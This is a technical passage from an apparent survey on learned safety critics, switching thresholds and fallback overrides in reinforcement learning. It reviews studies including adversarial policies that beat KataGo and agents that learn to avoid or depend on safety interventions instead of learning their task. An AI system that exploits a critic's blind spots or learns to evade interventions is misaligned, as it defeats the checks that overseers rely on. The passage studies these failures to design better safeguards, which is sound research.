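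Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show that two common warning signals can miss such errors: disagreement within an ensemble of networks that all predict the next state, and the gap between the critic's estimate and its one-step training target. They tested this on a simulated car that steers around an obstacle. After training, they added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicts.

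Neither the disagreement within the ensemble nor the gap between the critic and its target rose in time, and the cars that relied on these signals crashed. The networks in the ensemble had all learned from data without a slippery zone, so they made the same wrong prediction. The critic and its target both depended on the same wrong world model, so the gap between them stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. In both cases the estimates shared a source, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were correct.

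Cao and Bansal's own method compares the world model's predictions with what the robot then observes. Let $\hat z_t$ be the latent state that the model predicted for the present moment, and $z_t$ the one it infers once the current image arrives. The prediction error is $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$. From past errors the method computes a radius $q$, which tends to grow when errors exceed it and to shrink when they do not. The switch then uses the lowest value within that radius of the predicted next state:

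$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \,\le\, \min(q,\, q_{\max})} \hat V(z).$$

Suppose the estimate at the predicted state is 0.30 and falls by 0.4 per unit of distance in the steepest direction. With a radius of 0.1, the corrected value is 0.26. With a radius of 0.5, it is 0.10. If the switching threshold is 0.15, only the larger radius leads to an override. The cap $q_{\max}$ on the radius keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to any real situation. It is also the starting radius, so the switch overrides the agent more readily until some observations are available.

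In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the fallback steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal then tested a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's natural errors, their method failed least often and succeeded about as often as the alternatives. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its images, their method had the highest success rate. A filter based on ensemble disagreement failed less often in those tests, but the arm often stalled because that filter treats every unfamiliar state as unsafe.

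They also made 480 runs on a physical arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The runs replayed recorded movements, some of which had originally failed. When camera images were delayed by ten steps (two thirds of a second), their method rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the ensemble-based filter also rescued many of the failing runs.

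The method can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late if the first error is fatal. Its radius also grows with any prediction error, even about parts of the scene that don't affect safety, so the method can override the policy needlessly. The accompanying theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the bound is loose. With the settings for the simulated arm, it is 47 percent of the steps in a 100-step episode. The theorem does not bound how often the robot fails, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold if the calibration runs contain no recoveries.

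### A base policy that has changed

A critic that evaluates the base policy, like He and colleagues', still estimates values for the old policy after engineers update the policy. The correct values do not change for a critic that estimates the safest possible behaviour, but that critic may never have trained on the states the new policy reaches.

Training the critic alongside the policy keeps it current but can make it forget earlier failures. As Ju and colleagues' robot learned to walk, falls became rare, so nearly all the new data were safe. A critic trained mainly on such data can lose its ability to recognise the falls that occurred under earlier policies. Ju and colleagues therefore store unsafe examples separately and draw 80 percent of each training batch from that store.

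This remedy distorts the estimated probabilities. If 5 percent of real steps are unsafe, raising their share to 80 percent multiplies the estimated odds of failure in every state by 76. A state with a true risk of 1 percent then gets an estimate of about 43 percent, ignoring the lower weight Ju and colleagues give to more distant failures. A threshold chosen for true probabilities would cause needless overrides almost everywhere, so engineers have to choose a threshold that fits the distorted estimates or correct the estimates first.

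A switch can also perform poorly because the base policy never trained with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated game between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the opposite end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues trained a safety critic and a fallback policy against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail. They then added the resulting filter to four policies that had trained without it.

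With the filter, the share of games without a safety violation rose for all four policies, by up to 22.4 percentage points, while their win rates changed by no more than 7.4 points. The filter did worse in a version of the game with separate attackers and defenders, when applied to a policy whose training had ended each episode at the first violation. That policy's win rate fell from 68.1 to 46.0 percent, and its share of games without a violation stayed at about 69 percent. A policy that Wu and colleagues had trained with the filter from the start won 77.5 percent of games and had no violation in 87.9 percent.

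The paper explains that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupts them often. The critic's estimates may also be poor in states it rarely met, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations. Results for the policy that lost most varied widely between training runs.

### States that only the switch reaches

Switching between policies can create unfamiliar states even if the environment and both policies are unchanged since training. The delivery robot's base policy may never stop halfway through a turn on its own, but if an override stops the robot there, the base policy has to continue from that state. The threshold also determines the states in which the fallback takes over, so changing the threshold changes those states.

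Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems*, studied a simulated car that has to overtake one vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction. Their hand-written base policy holds a steady speed and heading without trying to avoid either vehicle. On its own, it collided or left the road in 23 of 50 trials. They trained five critics with the discounted reachability target, each with its own fallback policy. The five differed only in the random starting values of their networks.

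To set the threshold, Tabbara and colleagues measured how much each critic overestimates its own fallback. They took 10,000 states from separate runs, let the fallback act from each one and compared the margin it achieved with the critic's estimate. This addresses the weakness of ReGuard's critic, which overestimated its fallback's ability to recover. Let $\hat q(\alpha)$ be the size of overestimate that only a share $\alpha$ of these states exceeds. The base policy keeps control as long as

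$$\hat V(s') - \hat q(\alpha) > 0,$$

where $s'$ is the state its action would lead to. The switching threshold is therefore $\hat q(\alpha)$, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes it higher and the overrides earlier.

Earlier overrides should have meant fewer violations. Tabbara and colleagues found no such steady decline as they lowered $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.06$, the critics with the highest thresholds even had the most violations:

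| Controller | Switching threshold | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Base policy alone | none | 46% |

The paper offers two explanations. The first is the small number of trials, since two violations in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.5 and 14 percent. The second is distribution shift. During training, the fallback took over only when the estimated margin reached zero, so it learned mostly from states in which the base policy was about to become unsafe. A higher threshold gives the fallback control much further from danger, where its actions can be unpredictable and sometimes cause a crash.

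Chance could easily produce the differences between the four better critics, although it is unlikely to explain the gap between 1 violation and 11. But the table does not prove that early overrides caused the crashes. A critic gets a high threshold because its fallback does much worse than estimated, and a poor fallback would crash more often at any threshold. Lowering $\alpha$ for a single critic avoids this problem, but the small sample matters most in that comparison. Tabbara and colleagues propose training on runs with many different thresholds, which would test their explanation more directly.

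If the explanation is right, needless overrides can be dangerous as well as inefficient. In the reported comparison at $\alpha = 0.06$, every trial ended in either success or a violation, so no trial failed only because the car was late. Engineers who raise a threshold for safety should then also train the fallback in the states where it will take over.

### An ensemble and a test of the whole switch

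Tabbara and colleagues combined all five critics to reduce dependence on any one of them. The system overrides the base policy only if every critic rates the next state as unsafe by its own threshold. The fallback whose critic gives the highest corrected margin then takes over. In one version, that fallback stays in control until its critic rates the base policy's action as safe again. In the other, the system chooses among the five fallbacks at every step.

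Choosing the fallback again at every step led to violations in 4 percent of trials, compared with 6 percent for staying with one fallback. Used alone, the five critics averaged 8 percent, and the best had 2 percent. The ensemble had violations in only one more trial than its best critic, even though it included one that failed in 22 percent. With only critics 1 and 2, the ensemble had violations in 12 percent of trials, compared with 8 percent for critic 1 alone.

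The rule's weakness is that it acts on the most favourable of five estimates, so one critic's overestimate can prevent an override. This is another instance of the optimiser's curse, and subtracting each critic's typical overestimate only partly corrects for it. Pessimistic ensembles instead act on the least favourable estimates.

The calibration has another gap. Tabbara and colleagues collected the calibration states with a threshold of zero, but the finished switch uses a higher one and so visits different states. Their remedy is to test the finished switch itself. They run it from $N$ new starting states drawn from the conditions of use and count the $k$ runs with a violation. The probability that a further run is safe then follows the distribution

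$$\text{Beta}(N-k,\ k+1),$$

which becomes narrower as $N$ grows.

If 2 of 50 runs end in violations, the posterior mean of the safety rate is 94 percent, and engineers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at least about 88 percent. With the same share of violations in 1,000 runs, that lower limit rises to nearly 95 percent. The test does not require an accurate critic, because it is based only on observed violations. But its result is an average over starting states and applies only to the exact switch tested. A new threshold, base policy or type of traffic requires new runs.

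### Why searching for an approved action finds mistakes

A filter can encounter the critic's errors by accident, through changed dynamics or new thresholds, or systematically, through search. Some filters search for an alternative when the critic rejects the base policy's action, and stop once they find one it approves. Suppose the critic wrongly approves 1 percent of unsafe actions, and the robot is in a state where every action is unsafe. If the errors are independent, the chance that the critic approves an unsafe action rises from 1 percent for a single proposal to 63 percent for a search through up to 100 actions.

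The same critic's approval can be very reliable in one state and unreliable in another. Suppose the critic approves every safe action and 1% of unsafe ones. If 90 of 100 actions are safe, about one approved action in 900 is unsafe. If only one of the 100 is safe, about half of the approved actions are unsafe. Searches happen mostly in dangerous states, where safe actions are scarce, so the critic's average accuracy overstates how far its approval can be trusted there.

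A gradient search can make this worse. It repeatedly changes the action in the direction that raises the estimate fastest, and may reach actions unlike any in the training data, where training has not corrected overestimates. Wu and colleagues' filter uses such a search to find an approved action close to the one proposed, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none within a fixed number of steps. Staying close to the proposed action and limiting the number of steps both make the search less likely to end on an overestimated action, but they do not rule it out.

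Cao and Bansal's method also searches the critic's estimates, but it looks for the lowest value nearby. It therefore tends to find states that the critic wrongly rates as dangerous, which likely leads to needless overrides.

### Go programs that were confident while losing

An opponent that learns can run the same search over whole games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its network includes a value function that estimates the probability of winning. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the opponent could query the copy's network but not access its weights.

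One opponent won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the Go program KataGo, running at a setting well above the level of the best human players. The opponent steered games towards unusual positions that KataGo misjudges. It was otherwise weak and lost to amateurs, since beating it required only judging those positions correctly.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the decisive capture. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a game in which the estimate stayed high for many moves after the loss had become irreversible. A switch that called in a stronger player whenever the estimate fell too low would have done so only after the game could no longer be saved. The opponent's value network, which had trained on these games, gave less confident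 estimates that changed much more slowly.

Searching more continuations before each move made KataGo's estimates of the decisive positions more accurate, but KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move. A search of that size takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's developers began to include such positions in its training in December 2022, and the original opponent soon stopped winning. After further training, it again won 47 percent of games against a defended version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each against opponents trained specifically to beat it:

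| Defence | New opponents' win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on known losing positions | 91% with little search by the program, 56% against a later version with much more |
| Nine rounds of training attackers and defenders in turn | 81% with little search, 42% with much more |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% with much search |

Defending against a fixed attack was easy. In the nine-round experiment, the program learned to beat every earlier opponent almost every time, but a new opponent trained with less than 5 percent of the program's training compute won 81 percent of games against it. The defences did make attacking harder, and the same opponent won only 4 percent of games when the program searched eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training removed particular errors without teaching the network the general pattern behind them, which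 human players learn easily.

No later published defence appears to have withstood newly trained opponents. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 live stream that people can beat the best Go programs by playing in a deliberately foolish way, but it gives no test results. On the separate matter of ordinary playing strength, *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a head start of two stones.

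### Exploitability under a safety filter

An agent's results against ordinary opponents are a poor guide to its results against an opponent that adapts. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that, in a digital card game, agents closely matched in direct play differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The study trained only one such opponent per agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

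Wu and colleagues studied the same question for robots with a safety filter. They proved that a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged, does not make a robot exploitable. A policy's exploitability is the difference between the result of perfect play by both sides and the policy's result against its worst-case opponent. If two policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy. The proof does not cover filters whose critic makes errors.

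In the simulated game with two equal robots, the policy trained with the filter won 76.5 percent of games, more than any of eight alternatives. Its strongest opponent won 11 more games than it lost out of every 100, compared with 54 to 75 for the alternatives' strongest opponents. Four of the alternatives used the same filter but had trained without it, so adding a filter afterwards did little to make a policy hard to exploit. On hardware, the robot reached its target in seven of ten attacks against a human defender and held off a human attacker in seven of ten.

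With the filter, one simulated game in ten still involved a safety violation. The exploitability figures are lower bounds, because Wu and colleagues took the strongest opponent from a fixed pool of policies, none trained to beat the finished system. Measured the same way against a pool of ordinary Go programs, KataGo would have looked almost impossible to exploit. A stronger test would follow Tseng and colleagues by freezing the robot's policy together with its filter and training a new opponent against both.

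## From an error in the value to a wrong override

An error in the risk estimate changes what the system does only if the switching threshold lies between the estimate and the true risk. Suppose the threshold is 0.10. If the true risk is 0.90 and the critic estimates 0.50, the fallback takes over, as it should, despite the large error. If the true risk is 0.11 and the estimate is 0.09, the base policy wrongly stays in control, even though the error is only 0.02. Small errors therefore matter only in states near the threshold, and a critic's average error over all states may not reflect how large its errors are there.

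### The threshold that the costs imply

Where the threshold should lie depends on what failures and overrides cost. Let $p$ be the probability of failure if the base policy stays in control, $C_F$ the cost of a failure and $C_O$ the cost of an override, such as a late parcel. If the fallback removes the danger completely, an override costs $C_O$ for certain, while leaving the base policy in control costs $p\,C_F$ on average. The override is worthwhile when $p\,C_F > C_O$, so the threshold is

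$$t = \frac{C_O}{C_F}.$$

If the fallback can also fail, the gap $\Delta$ between the two failure probabilities takes the place of $p$.

Medical researchers use the same calculation to decide whom to treat. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* sets the threshold at the cost of an unneeded intervention divided by the sum of that cost and the net benefit of a needed one. In its cancer example, the cost is 5 and the net benefit is 80, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6 percent. For the robot, the net benefit of a needed override is $C_F - C_O$, so the formula again reduces to $C_O/C_F$.

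A threshold also implies how much worse one error is than the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a doctor who treats at a 5 percent risk regards an untreated disease as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. By the same reasoning, the delivery robot's threshold of 0.10 implies that a collision is only ten times as bad as a late parcel, which few people would accept.

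Even with those costs, wrong decisions differ widely in how much they lose. Taking a late parcel as the unit of cost, a collision costs 10:

| True risk | Estimate | Decision | Expected cost | Cost of the better decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.08 | No override | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.11 | 0.09 | No override | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | Override | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The loss from a wrong decision is $C_F\,|p - t|$, which approaches zero as the true risk $p$ approaches the threshold $t$. Near the threshold, even a small error can change the decision, but the resulting loss is small. Large losses come from large errors in states that are clearly dangerous or clearly safe. A critic that is slightly wrong everywhere may therefore do less harm than one that is accurate in most states but badly wrong in a few.

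The formula assumes a calibrated critic. Suppose a collision is 100 times as bad as a late parcel, so that $t = 0.01$, but the critic's estimate is only a quarter of the true risk in every state. At a true risk of 0.03 it estimates 0.0075, so the robot crosses, and the expected loss is equivalent to 3 late parcels instead of 1. The switch acts only when the true risk exceeds 0.04, as if a collision were just 25 times as bad as a late parcel. This error doesn't change the critic's AUROC, because dividing every estimate by four leaves their order unchanged.

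Engineers who knew about this error could correct for it by dividing the threshold by four as well. But no single adjustment works if the critic underestimates the risk in some states and overestimates it in others.

Calibration gets harder as failures get more serious. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a late parcel, the override threshold is a collision risk of 0.001. An average error of 0.01 would be excellent for most purposes, but it is ten times this threshold, so the critic would have to be far more accurate in the safest states. Checking that accuracy takes a lot of data, because a thousand runs at a risk of 0.001 contain one failure on average.

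### From steps to episodes

The switch makes a decision at every step, so even rare errors can affect most episodes. If a false alarm occurs with probability $q$ at each step, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1-q)^T.$$

If the critic raises a false alarm at each step with independent probability $q = 0.01$, the chance of at least one needless override in a 500-step episode, which lasts 50 seconds at ten steps a second, is about 99.3 percent. To keep needless overrides to one episode in ten, the critic could raise a false alarm at only about one step in 4,700.

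Errors at neighbouring steps are rarely independent, because the critic receives almost the same input at each one. If every false alarm lasts ten steps, a 1 percent rate per step means an average of half a false alarm per 500-step episode, and about 39 percent of episodes contain at least one. If the cause affects a whole episode, as a dirty camera lens does, the false alarms may fill 1 percent of episodes and not occur in the rest. The average episode has five false-alarm steps in both cases, just as it would if the errors were independent. The rate per step therefore doesn't determine how many episodes the switch disrupts, so engineers also have to count the disrupted episodes.

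Correlated errors cause needless overrides in fewer episodes, but they make missed overrides much more likely. Suppose the fallback can still prevent a collision at any of ten successive steps, and the critic misses the danger at each step with probability 0.3. If the errors are independent, the critic misses it at all ten steps only about six times in a million. If the critic makes the same error at every step because the van is hidden from the camera, the probability stays at 0.3. Averaging the estimate over several steps doesn't reduce such persistent errors, and it delays the override.

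### Errors that can and cannot be undone

A needless override is often reversible. For example, a robot may stop at a kerb, then return to its base policy when the risk estimate falls a moment later. After a missed override, a later one can help only if it comes before the system enters an irrecoverable state.

The timing of an error therefore matters as well as its size. If the robot can brake at any of the next three steps, overlooking the van at the first two does no harm as long as the switch acts at the third, but overlooking it at the third step as well causes the collision.

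A lower threshold is safer only if the fallback is harmless where the additional overrides occur. A car that stops needlessly on a motorway may cause a crash. The fallback can also be dangerous if it takes over in an unfamiliar state, as Tabbara and colleagues suspected in their overtaking experiments.

Frequent switching also causes problems that no single override would. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a pattern that control engineers call chattering, in which the system alternates between the two policies because the base policy takes no account of the switch and keeps proposing the same unsafe action. The delivery robot might edge forward, back away and edge forward again until the parcel is hours late, although each override, considered alone, was correct. Noise in an estimate near the threshold can produce the same behaviour when there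 is no real danger. In some systems, alternating rapidly between two controllers can make the whole system unstable, although each controller is stable alone.

A common way to reduce switching between the agent's policy and the override is to hand control back only when the risk is well below the level that triggered the override. However, this makes each needless override last longer.

### SAILR's advantage rule

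*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proves a bound on the total harm that individual errors cause over a whole run. Its algorithm, SAILR, uses a switch to protect an agent during training and removes the switch once the agent has learned to act safely.

Its critic estimates $\hat Q(s,a)$, the discounted probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the fallback policy $\mu$ acts from then on. Let $\hat Q(s,\mu)$ be the average of this estimate over the fallback's own actions. SAILR overrides the base policy when

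$$\hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the switching threshold. The left-hand side is an advantage measured in risk, so a positive number means that the proposed action is more dangerous than the fallback's. At the kerb, the fallback might have a risk of 0.01 if it acts now and 0.06 if the base policy takes one more step first. The difference is 0.05, so SAILR overrides the step if $\eta$ is below 0.05.

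On the ice, the robot fails with probability 0.90 under either policy, so the difference is zero and the base policy keeps control. Wagener and colleagues consider this an improvement on rules that limit the level of risk, which can be too conservative in states where the fallback is useless.

### How far the critic may be wrong

The proof requires the critic to be nearly consistent with itself. SAILR's rule is $\sigma$-admissible if, for every safe state and every action, $\hat Q(s,a)$ lies between 0 and $\gamma$ and

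$$\hat Q(s,a) + \sigma \ \ge\ c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(s',\mu)\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $c$ is 1 when the system first enters a failure state and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the risk that the critic's estimates for the next state imply for the present action, and $\sigma$ is the largest amount by which the present estimate may fall short of it. Suppose the critic puts an action's risk at 0.05 but rates the state it leads to at 0.10. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the implied risk is 0.099, so $\sigma$ must be at least 0.049.

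If $\sigma = 0$, the critic never underestimates the fallback's risk. It may overestimate that risk, as long as the estimates satisfy the inequality. A positive $\sigma$ allows underestimates of up to $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, because a small shortfall at each step can accumulate.

Let $F$ be the discounted probability that the switched system fails, and let $\hat Q(s_0,\mu)$ be the critic's estimate for the fallback, averaged over starting states. Wagener and colleagues prove that, for any base policy,

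$$F \ \le\ \hat Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\ 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof is similar to that of the Teacher-Student bound, but uses the fallback's estimated risk instead of the return. A step under the base policy adds at most $\eta$ to that risk, and the critic's inconsistency adds at most $\sigma$ at any step. The cap of $2\gamma$ has no practical effect, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ it allows an excess of 198 in a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

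Now suppose a critic differs by up to $\delta$ from one that meets the condition with $\sigma = 0$. Its estimate for the present action may be $\delta$ too low while its estimate for the next state is $\delta$ too high, so $\sigma$ rises to $(1+\gamma)\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0$, very small errors use up most of the guarantee:

| Largest critic error $\delta$ | $\sigma$ | Extra failure probability in the theorem | Extra failure probability in the proof |
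|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00199 | 0.199 | 0.17 |
| 0.005 | 0.00995 | 0.995 | 0.50 |

The last column comes from an intermediate step of the proof, which is tighter than the final theorem. With $m = \sigma + \eta$, that step gives

$$F \ \le\ \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\hat Q(s_0,\mu) + m}{(1-\gamma) + m},$$

and the table takes the fallback's own risk at the start as zero. This version accounts for the fact that a system can fail only once, so it never exceeds 1. An error of 0.005 therefore leaves the published bound almost empty, while the tighter one still limits the failure probability to one half. Neither would reassure the owner of a robot.

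Both versions limit a discounted probability, in which a failure at step 100 counts for 37 percent of its full weight. They therefore barely limit the probability of failure near the end of a 500-step episode.

### What needless overrides cost the agent

SAILR trains the agent in a modified version of the task where any override ends the run with a reward of −1. The agent learns to avoid overrides, so engineers can later remove the override mechanism. The theorem gives the finished agent the same safety bound plus $\varepsilon$, the amount by which training falls short of the best possible return in the modified task.

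If the switch blocks good behaviour during training, however, the agent never learns it. Let $\pi^*$ be any policy one would have liked the agent to learn, and $P(\pi^*)$ the discounted probability that the switch would override it at some point. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected return and each reward lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the largest possible return is 100, so overriding the desired policy with probability 0.05 allows a loss of 10. The proof again contains a tighter result, with the factor $1 + 1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $2/(1-\gamma)$, which reduces this to about 5.

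False alarms at individual steps add up here too. If the switch has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly overriding the desired policy at each step, $P(\pi^*)$ is about 0.50. Under the tighter result, the loss can then be as large as about 51, half of the largest possible return.

The theorem also requires every state to have at least one action that the switch would accept. SAILR's rule ensures this, because the action with the lowest estimated risk always has an advantage of zero or less. Without such an action, an agent may do better to collect a reward now and accept the penalty for an override later. That agent will go on to fail once engineers remove the switch.

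### Experiments with SAILR

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots with $\gamma = 0.99$. The point robot earns reward for moving quickly around a circle but must stay inside a region narrower than the circle. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, must keep one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. They used ten random seeds for the point robot and eight for the half-cheetah.

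The point robot's fallback brakes. In one version of SAILR, neural networks trained on ten million examples estimated the risk, and the threshold was 0.08. Two other versions simulated the fallback with a model of the robot and used a threshold of zero. One of these models used half the robot's true mass, so it predicted braking twice as strong as the robot could achieve.

All three versions earned higher returns than the alternatives, which included CPO. They also violated the constraints less during training and were safer afterwards. On the half-cheetah, SAILR caused orders of magnitude fewer violations during training, and the trained agents earned returns comparable to CPO's.

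One version of the override rule for the half-cheetah looked only one step ahead. There were no violations during training, but the agents trained with this rule were consistently unsafe once it was removed. Wagener and colleagues attribute this to states in which the one-step rule would have rejected every action. Agents trained with a version that planned 16 steps ahead remained safe.

These results depended on how the critic's cost was defined. Wagener and colleagues used a cost that rises steadily as the robot approaches the boundary. For the point robot, the cost starts at a distance of 0.5 and reaches 1 at the boundary, so a small error in the predicted position changes the estimate only slightly. With the original cost, which counted only actual failures, only the version with the correct model combined high returns with safe training. When the model had the wrong mass, violations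 accumulated during training, and the trained agents had lower returns and were less safe.

### Why the bound can far exceed the harm

The theorem gives no useful bound for the successful experiments. It bounds a probability, but a threshold of 0.08 alone adds 8 to the bound, and the half-cheetah's planner used a threshold of 0.2, which adds 20. The low violation rates are evidence that the method worked on these tasks, but the theorem does not explain them.

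The bound is so large because it assumes that the critic's largest error in any state, even one the robot never visits, occurs at every step and always in the harmful direction. It also has to hold for every base policy, including one that exploits each error. In most runs, the errors partly cancel, the base policy does not exploit them, and a later override can correct an earlier mistake.

In the worst case, SAILR lets risk build up over many small steps, even with an exact critic. Suppose the threshold $\eta$ is 0.005 and each step of the base policy raises the fallback's risk by 0.004. SAILR never overrides, because it compares each action only with what the fallback could achieve from the current state. After 100 steps, the robot is in a position from which the fallback fails 40 percent of the time. A limit of 0.10 on the level of risk would have triggered an override after about 25 steps.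 SAILR's comparison with the fallback stops it from overriding in hopeless states, but also makes it insensitive to a slow loss of safety. An agent that earns reward by moving forward in small steps could learn this behaviour, since no single step brings a penalty.

### What agents learn from overrides

During training with a switch, the log must distinguish the action the agent proposes from the action the system executes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action. Suppose the robot proposes to cross in front of a van and the fallback stops it. If the log records a safe crossing, the critic learns that crossing in front of a van is safe. Even a correct override can therefore cause the kind of error that leads to missed overrides later.

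During a hard override, the executed action no longer depends on the agent's policy, so the outcome provides no gradient for improving that policy (*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, 2026). Langlois and Everitt (2021) found in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some algorithms learn as if the overrides did not exist, while others adapt to avoid overrides that reduce their reward.

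An agent can also come to rely on the switch. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with various kinds of switch, and tested them with the switch on and off. The table gives average success rates for one learning algorithm, PPO, with a switch that simulates the fallback before each decision:

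| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Success with the switch | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence varied between agents that differed only in their random seeds. A penalty for overrides made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Across all the experiments, the most reliable way to get an agent that worked alone was to train it with no switch and penalise actual violations. This lets the agent commit violations during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a spacecraft.

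An agent's dependence on the switch matters even if the switch stays in place, because an agent that relies on it makes more dangerous proposals, which gives the critic more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the critic has a 1 percent chance of missing each dangerous proposal, independently of the others. If the agent makes one such proposal per episode, the critic misses it in 1 percent of episodes. If the agent makes 50, the critic misses at least one in about 40 percent of episodes, although it is equally accurate in both cases.

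Training with the switch that the system will later use can have the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues argue that their robots learned strategies that avoided unnecessary overrides. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter for a drifting car sped up training, raised the average reward, and corrected the agent less often as training went on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that such training need not reduce the performance an agent eventually reaches, provided the filter is permissive enough, which a learned critic that raises many false alarms is not.

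False alarms harm learning most where the agent could get the highest returns. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains its filter more often from states in high-return runs.

An agent can learn to avoid overrides without learning its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander with an emergency stop that ended the run if the craft descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid the stop stayed away from the ground and never landed. Their method, RIFT, also keeps the agent close to an earlier policy that imitates successful landings, and agents trained with it learned to land.

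Pronovost and colleagues then added errors to a different emergency stop, which acted when an action's value fell too far below that of the best one. RIFT still landed successfully in 95 percent of tests when the stop had failed to act at 99 percent of the steps where it should have. The success rate fell to 61 percent when false alarms had interrupted about 99 percent of otherwise successful training episodes. Needless overrides were more harmful for learning in a simulator because they end the episode and the agent loses the experience it would have gained from the rest of it, while a missed stop only weakens the signal to the agent. On a physical robot, however, a single missed override can destroy the machine.

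How the training algorithm treats the end of an interrupted run also matters. When Pronovost and colleagues recorded each stop as a true ending, with no reward possible afterwards, the agent learned to put avoiding stops above everything else and its success rate fell sharply, even though the stops carried no explicit penalty. They avoided this by having the critic estimate the value of what would have followed. SAILR does treat an override as an ending, but its agent also receives the reward for the task itself, so it gains little from only avoiding overrides.

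## Pessimistic and uncertainty-aware critics

A missed override usually does more harm than an unnecessary one, so engineers sometimes train a critic to overestimate risk, or to output a measure of its uncertainty that can also trigger an override.

A pessimistic critic that adds 0.03 to every risk estimate has the same effect as lowering the switching threshold by 0.03, so it prevents some missed overrides but causes more needless ones. A pessimistic critic improves on a lower threshold only if it adds the most where the plain estimate is furthest below the true risk. Checking this requires the rates of both missed and needless overrides.

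### Conservative training

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate the probability of failure while an agent is still learning. They adapted conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed logs that deliberately underestimates the return of actions the logs rarely contain. For risk, caution means overestimating, so they reversed the sign. Their critic minimises

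$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim D}\left[\hat Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \pi}\left[\hat Q(s,a)\right]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(\hat Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right],$$

where $D$ is the stored experience, $y$ is the usual training target for risk and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term. The squared error is ordinary training. The added term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose and lowers them for the actions in the data.

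For a critic that stores a separate number for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives the result of one update:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = y + \lambda\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_D(a \mid s)} - 1\right),$$

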